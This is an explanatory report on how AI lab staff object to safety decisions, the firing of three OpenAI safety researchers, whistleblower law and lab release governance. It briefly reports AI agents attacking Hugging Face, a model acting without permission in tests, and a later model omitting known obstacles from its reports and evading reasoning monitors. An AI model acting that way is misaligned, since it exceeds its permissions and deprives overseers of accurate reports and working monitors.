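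Warnings about OpenAI's information security took years to have any visible effect. Some staff were raising them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one source said. The Hugging Face attack a month earlier, rather than the staff warnings, may have prompted the move.

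An employee who objects in conversation has little protection. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove it, and that the remaining staff will judge for themselves why she was fired.

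### Formal reports

A formal report goes to a compliance officer, a hotline or the board, and leaves a record of what the company knew and when. The reporting channel is protected if a law or company policy forbids retaliation against staff who use it.

Outsiders rarely learn what happens to these reports unless they end badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company used a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds his account credible and notes that OpenAI at least told him which action led to his firing. The board heard his concerns, but his account doesn't show what the board did about them.

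The best statistical evidence on formal reporting comes from other industries. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 1.2 million internal reports by employees of American public companies, using records from NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting hotlines. In *Research: Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (2018), a summary for Harvard Business Review, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in staff use of a company's reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years. The Journal of Accounting Research published the full study in 2020.

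These figures are correlations. A well-run company may encourage its staff to speak up and also break fewer laws, without the first causing the second. Every company in the sample already had a reporting system, so the study can't show what happens when a company installs one. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the harm that concerns safety staff at a frontier lab, since a vague contract may never lead to one. But the study is evidence against the common assumption that many reports are a bad sign, so a lab couldn't show that its staff were content by announcing that it had received hardly any safety reports.

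### Open letters

An open letter reaches executives, journalists and politicians at the same time. The signatories get some protection from their numbers, because a company can't easily fire hundreds of people. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. That rule probably protects an employee who signs an appeal to the government more than one who criticizes her employer's latest contract.

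Staff at the labs signed at least two notable letters in 2026. The first, the February letter on military use of AI, had 96 signatories from OpenAI. It did not prevent the Pentagon deal, and its effect on the later surveillance amendment, if any, is hard to separate from the effect of the public backlash.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed the Hugging Face attack in July. Its signatories asked the US government to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put their number at 1,386 in a post that thezvi quotes, and guessed that this was 8–10% of frontier lab staff. KJZZ's NPR report, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, gives the number as more than a thousand. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to a letter by Wang and two colleagues.

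In September, Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The title of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, echoed that of the staff letter. The staff had therefore given their employers a word for the idea and perhaps made them more willing to endorse it. But the staff had asked the government to act, and President Trump rejected the leaders' calls within two days.

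In an earlier letter, from June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wanted to be able to raise risks inside their companies and in public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

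### What departing staff said

A resignation can attract more attention than a letter with a thousand signatures. The people behind five of the best-known departures from OpenAI and Anthropic had different complaints, though their departures are often cited together as evidence that the labs are neglecting safety.

| Who left | Position | Main complaint | Type of complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | His team lacked compute, and products came before safety | Resources, product choices |
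| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic | The world faces several connected crises, and people struggle to act on their values | General risk |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead OpenAI to exploit what users confide | Product choices |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher at Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | General risk |
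| David Robinson, October 2026 | Leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI moves from launch to launch without enough care | Product choices, general risk |

None of the five complained about a rushed deal or announcement. Kalinowski did, when she resigned over the Pentagon agreement, which makes her unusual.

Leike's complaint was the most specific about resources. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly within days. They said it was acceptable to delay releases to meet the company's safety bar. They had already disbanded his team, so their reassurance did not bring it more compute.

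Sharma and Hitzig left within days of each other for largely different reasons, though Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, treated that week's departures as one story about researchers who build safety guardrails. Sharma wrote in his public farewell letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. Hitzig made a much narrower objection in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. She feared that a company earning money from advertising would come under pressure to use the very private things people tell a chatbot.

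Coxon said he had resigned partly because those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). His warning was thus about the whole industry. He had been alarmed by METR's account of an accident in which agents from OpenAI, a rival lab, attacked Hugging Face.

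Robinson came closest to complaining about haste. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants labs to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's argument was about launches, although someone who believes that OpenAI launches products too quickly may well suspect that it signs agreements too quickly too.

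Coxon's resignation had the largest visible effect. Alarm about AI grew in Congress, where Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers to show that they take reasonable precautions. But he did not start that effort, since House members had introduced two bills on frontier AI in July, as WLRN notes, and the Hugging Face attack had already worried both parties.

### Why resignations are a poor measure

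Nobody knows how many employees objected to a decision and stayed, but the number could be large. At OpenAI alone, 394 people signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in favor of slowing AI development, while only a handful of staff have resigned publicly over safety. Signing did not necessarily mean opposing the company, since Altman later backed the idea. Even so, counting only resignations would greatly underestimate the concern.

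People who leave publicly are an unrepresentative sample of those who object. They can afford to leave, they are willing to be quoted, and editors think their jobs make them worth quoting. An employee whose visa depends on her job, or who would lose shares, may agree with Robinson but say nothing. Others leave quietly, and some are not free to explain why.

OpenAI used to make it particularly expensive for staff to speak out. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down only after journalists reported on the agreements, according to Sayidali and colleagues. People who had signed earlier may have had equally serious complaints.

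A sudden run of resignations can mean that a lab's conduct has worsened, that leaving has become easier, or that journalists are more interested. A regular anonymous survey would be more informative, especially if it asked staff whether they had raised a concern about a particular agreement before the company announced it and what happened next.

### Disclosure to outsiders

An employee can take an objection to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or an outside researcher. She needs the most legal protection when she uses this route, because she may be disclosing confidential information and the company may fire or sue her.

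In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, as Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports. Senators demanded answers from OpenAI after receiving a disclosure that included one of the few staff allegations that haste had weakened a governance commitment. The disclosure alleged that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing and so undermined its 2023 pledge to the White House, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. This allegation concerns how OpenAI carried out the pledge, not how quickly the pledge was drafted.

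Staff who investigate accidents or arrange evaluations also talk to outsiders as part of their jobs. The year's most bitter dispute between a lab and its safety staff was about such conversations, which are harder to classify than a complaint to a regulator.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began an internal investigation into the leak.

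Security staff questioned several employees, including Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the proposal Balesni had shared on Slack. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help examine the Hugging Face logs. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October.

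All three had been prominent in OpenAI's safety work. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. Wang co-led the programme that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. All three had also publicly criticised the company's direction, and Korbak had once posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to do so.

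OpenAI says the three researchers' opinions had nothing to do with their firing. In a statement on 9 October (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not say what it was. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

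The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and were not the source of the leak. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to The Information. Each of the three describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
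- Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He had shared his proposal on model designs with Greenblatt, but says that he first removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it.
- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for recruiting, and says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint about her unexplained.

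The two sides agree that some of the researchers used Signal to talk to an outsider, but disagree about whether a clear rule forbade what the researchers did. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If so, OpenAI had invited outside investigators before settling how its staff should talk to them. The researchers would then have borne the risk of unfinished terms, much as assessors and the public did after Altman's September pledge.

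Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they were troublesome. To test this, an investigator would need the written policies that applied in August, the messages OpenAI objected to, and evidence of how it treated other employees who had done the same things. OpenAI has published none of these. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is normal practice and sometimes protects the employee, but here the employees are asking for the reasons.

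### The letter and what followed

The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which have different powers over safety decisions. They published it on 8 October. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", and should not use the dismissals as a reason to retreat from it.
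2. It should preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and labs should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts, and state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, but thezvi points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. On the first request, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on terms that former OpenAI safety researchers found unacceptable. The agreements also relate to the third request because they specify which employees some of the assessors may talk to. In those cases, staff now have clearer rules on contact with assessors, but the rules are more restrictive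 than the researchers wanted.

A lab can write such rules more generously, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's staff access in October. It told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models), which it considered likely to leak. The rule would still have stopped an employee from discussing the subject at the centre of OpenAI's leak inquiry, but she would have known that beforehand.

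The researchers say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues, and Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that staff were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, and OpenAI says its staff hold critical debates about safety every day. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining employees can't know what conduct to avoid if the company won't describe it.

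On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November, asking what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but no court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have ruled on the dismissals so far.

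### What the law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that this did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A few newer rules also cover dangers that are legal.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | Would it cover a lawful but vague deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Rarely |
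| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | No, unless the announcement is itself unlawful |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Only if the danger is specific |
| Federal law on defence contractors | Employees of Pentagon contractors | Gross mismanagement of a contract, abuse of authority, a breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Possibly |
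| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | No |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Only if the danger is specific |

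SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law designed most directly for frontier labs. It forbids labs to punish covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or to use contracts that would prevent such reports. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on its response. It must also show reports to its directors every quarter, which takes objections past the managers who may have caused the problem.

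Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI law restricted who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The law covers only staff who work on critical safety incidents, so a robotics manager like Kalinowski would probably fall outside it.

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI had read the surveillance clause on 27 February and noticed that it did not mention data bought from brokers. SB 53 would do little to protect her, even though her job might be one it covers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and her only objection is to lawful activity that the contract would allow.

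The federal law on defence contractors fits the case better because it covers the negotiation of a Pentagon contract as well as its performance. She could take her concern to Congress, the department's inspector general or the person at her company responsible for investigating misconduct. But she would need to reasonably believe that she had evidence of gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, illegality or a specific danger, and an ambiguous clause usually doesn't amount to any of these. The law refers to contracts and grants, so it may not apply if the deal is an "other transaction".

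European law would not help either, because the EU whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

She would have a stronger case if the company's announcement overstated the deal. If OpenAI told the public that its contract banned a form of surveillance that the contract allowed, she might reasonably believe the statement was deceptive under consumer-protection law. California's general whistleblower law would then protect her if she reported the statement to the Federal Trade Commission, the attorney general or her own manager. SB 53 separately prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large lab's compliance with its safety framework, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

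Vague terms weaken both a safety commitment and the protection of staff who object. If a rule is precise, an employee can check a release against it and report a breach, and several laws will protect her. If the rule is too vague to break, she can only argue that it should have been stricter, and she has to rely on her manager's goodwill.

### Company policies and non-disparagement agreements

Labs could fill this gap themselves, because a company can promise not to punish any good-faith objection, including one about a lawful deal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, gives staff several internal contacts and an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation against people who use them in good faith. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic's channel had the same weakness as the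 laws, since an employee could not use it to object that a new agreement was badly drafted.

A company also judges complaints under its own policy, at least at first. OpenAI's ban on retaliation did not settle the dispute over the three dismissals, because OpenAI denied that retaliation had occurred. A policy would be more credible if someone outside management decided such cases and gave the employee written reasons.

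Non-disparagement agreements have become less of an obstacle. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would stop using them in ordinary departures and released most former employees from theirs. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Federal rules already forbid companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, and SB 53 overrides any contract that blocks the disclosures it covers. Confidentiality duties remain and probably matter more for deals, because an employee who is free to criticize an agreement may still be unable to quote the terms they object to.

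Congress has been considering wider protection since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and their incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill would protect far more people than SB 53, including contractors and former staff. But an employee who thought a surveillance clause was too loose would still have to identify the specific danger it created, possibly before anyone had used the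 system.

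## Who inside a lab can delay or block a decision

An employee who convinces her colleagues that a deal is too vague still needs someone with the power to stop it. The labs have published some detail about who can hold back a model, but much less about who can hold back a contract or an announcement.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps a new model goes through before release. Staff first test whether it has dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research, and report the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, then judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold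 could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. The group also reads a report on the safeguards, then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or changing the plan.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without consulting the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". He appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group has no power to decide on a release, but it has the final say on some earlier questions, such as whether the framework covers a doubtful case.

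This arrangement has some advantages. One person is clearly responsible for each release, and the company must document the group's reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled it would have trouble hiding that from them. But the advisers know that he can decline to reappoint anyone who objects too often.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the framework, the committee can demand information and review the chief executive's decisions, which the board can reverse. The update also gave the committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, and OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general confirmed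 that authority in October 2025.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and OpenAI risks penalties if it fails to follow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. According to the campaign, the new document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If that is correct, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaching the document that exposes it to penalties. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

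### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two founder-controlled labs

Anthropic formally gave its safety official a stronger position. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force from May 2025 until the February 2026 rewrite, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. This arguably gave the officer a veto. The two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

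In October 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist. Kaplan is senior enough to be hard to ignore, and he understands the tests. But he also co-founded the company, owns part of it and leads the research that the policy is supposed to restrain, so he is not an independent check in the way that an outside official might be.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but further from daily decisions. Anthropic designed it in 2023 as a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who, after a few years, can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without their consent. The trust can influence who sits on the board, but it has no vote on particular models or contracts. If the trustees disliked a deal, they could replace directors,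 but probably long after the company had signed it.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, staff draw up a response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, and one or more corporate councils review and approve the plan. The framework lists several councils as examples but doesn't specify which of them must approve. Google has no counterpart to OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust.

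| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Google DeepMind, framework of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the model | Staff who compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who run the tests |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and sometimes outside experts | Staff who draft the response plan |
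| Decides | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Can overrule | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | The board, which sees the decision before deployment | The framework names nobody |
| Chooses the people | The chief executive appoints the advisers; the nonprofit appoints the company's directors | The trust can choose a majority of directors | The framework does not say |

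Meta's February 2025 framework left approval of a model to a leadership team, which received the reviewers' assessments. xAI's August 2025 framework assigned a "risk owner" to each danger. The two companies differ from other labs mainly in that their founders control them. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI's parent company, SpaceX, so either founder can remove a director who tries to overrule him.

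### Whether these powers cover contracts and pledges

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly cross a capability threshold and that no earlier safeguards report covers. It does not mention government contracts or public pledges. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Surveillance of Americans would not meet that definition, and neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons is among the framework's three categories of dangerous capability. Under this framework alone, OpenAI's leaders could sign the Pentagon agreement without asking the Safety Advisory Group about surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two issues critics raised.

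A contract could still come before the group indirectly. The framework covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier safety reports inapplicable. The "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed Pentagon papers might have been such a change, since a model that seldom refuses requests could lose one of its defences against helping with a biological weapon. OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Most of the public argument was about other words, such as "intentionally" in the surveillance clause. Those would not have changed the model, so the group would have had no reason to review them.

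Anthropic's policy of May 2025 came closest to covering deals. It listed "reviewing major contracts" among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, meaning partnerships to deploy the company's models. But the officer was to check only that a contract was consistent with the policy, which concerned catastrophic risks. He could have objected to a deal that removed safeguards against biological weapons, but would have found little in the policy about location data bought from brokers. The policy also did not give him the right to refuse a contract.

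Google's framework also covers only severe risks from a model's capabilities. The week Google published the February 2025 version, it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That pledge was in Google's AI principles, a separate document, and the safety framework gave its councils no say over changes to those principles.

The scope of OpenAI's board committee is the hardest to determine, because public descriptions of it differ. When OpenAI restructured, two state attorneys general obtained a condition that the committee would oversee safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security", which could be much broader. Putting a model on the Pentagon's classified network is a deployment. OpenAI has not published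 the definition that would determine whether a clause on how officers use that model relates to "safety and security". Not For Private Gain has asked the company to release the relevant contract language and to say whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement.

These provisions cover public pledges even less. None requires a chief executive to consult a safety body before making a promise on the company's behalf, so Altman broke no rule in the framework when he matched Amodei's evaluator pledge within a day. The board committee gained a role only in November, when Transluce's terms allowed it to bring access disputes to the committee.

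The exception is the safety framework, which is also a public pledge. OpenAI's advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy. The need for board approval didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, but it ensured that the directors considered the change first. The labs could require the same kind of review for other safety promises, although this could be too slow for a chief executive who wants to respond to a rival the same day.

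### How twelve safety frameworks compare on paper

The gaps at these labs are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives quotations and reasons for every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

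The companies could do much better by copying one another. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, and the gap between the median and the best was larger than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some of the science of measuring AI risk does not exist yet.

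Few of the frameworks created a senior role for managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for significant steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. An employee who wanted to stop a release would often not know from the framework whom to persuade.

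The study graded companies' documents, not their actions. For example, OpenAI got no credit for a risk officer, although its board committee has delayed models. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also led the work that supplied the benchmark, so the low scores partly measure how far companies depart from his own view of good practice. Anthropic's lead in the scores is also out of date, because the company rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared.

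### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has used its power to delay a release. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. The same kind of fault had led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July.

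It is unclear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated was responsible for it, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The board committee could also have required it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, describes safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. The conclusions may go to the advisory group, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves open whether the group has to see every case.

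Who shelved the model matters because the possible decision-makers have different incentives. If Altman did it after reading the test results, the case shows that bad news reached him and that he was willing to give up a launch, but not that anyone could have stopped him if he had wanted to go ahead. If the board committee insisted, the case would be evidence of a real check on management. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time, with its security failures in the news and politicians asking questions, so even a clear account of this decision might be weak evidence of how it would act under less pressure.

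Kolter has given better evidence that the committee uses its powers. Testifying in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as Not For Private Gain quotes him. He said that the committee had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. His court testimony is more reliable than a company blog post, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that the committee was powerful, or that it asked only for delays management could easily accept.

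The delay to the Astra line was short. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for cybersecurity and as its first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, discusses the model's system card, a safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI reports there that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The company evidently judged these results good enough to release the model, but outsiders can't tell whether it had fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1.

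OpenAI also wants a checkpoint earlier in the process. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the *Journal*'s report, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put the practice into effect. Such a rule would address a gap, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, long before anyone had to approve a release, but its strength would depend on who could reject the documents.

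The GPT-6.1 case is only a partial guide to what would happen with a doubtful contract. A safety researcher can show the chief executive that a model has a high failure rate in tests, but nobody can run a comparable test on the word "intentionally" in a contract. OpenAI also controlled the release date, and it lost some revenue and perhaps some prestige by delaying. When a customer sets the deadline, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, a lab that delays can lose the deal.

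### The attorneys general's conditions

Two state governments have made it harder for OpenAI to take away its board committee's authority. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, those that matter most for safety decisions are:

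- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
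- By late October 2026, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.
- The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission.

These conditions are firmer than anything in the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI agreed to them with public officials and can't rewrite them alone. The first could matter a great deal to a rushed contract. If the Pentagon deal counted as a "safety and security issue", the directors would have had to ignore the revenue and the chance to displace a rival. But that phrase is undefined, so it's unclear whether the deal would have counted.

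In September 2026 the campaign published an assessment of all 20 conditions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, because nobody outside the company could confirm them. It rated one condition partly met and one uncertain, and said it was too early to judge two. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the remaining three: the duty to consider only the mission, the duty to provide resources, and the requirement that most directors be independent. Although the campaign opposed the restructuring and its rating system leaves room for harsh judgements, it did not declare any condition broken.

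Its most practical complaint is that the committee's members, who are part-time directors, may have no staff to help them oversee the company. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to do this. Without such staff, the members would depend on the company to tell them what has gone wrong. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign takes his answer as a sign that the board's leaders underrate the nonprofit's oversight role, but he had been asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers and may not have been describing that role.

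The two boards also have nearly the same members. When the campaign wrote its report, Kolter was the only director who sat on just the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had not yet named a second. The two directors it had recently added sit on both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. A director on both boards who wants the nonprofit's board to block a lucrative contract has to oppose a company she also helps direct.

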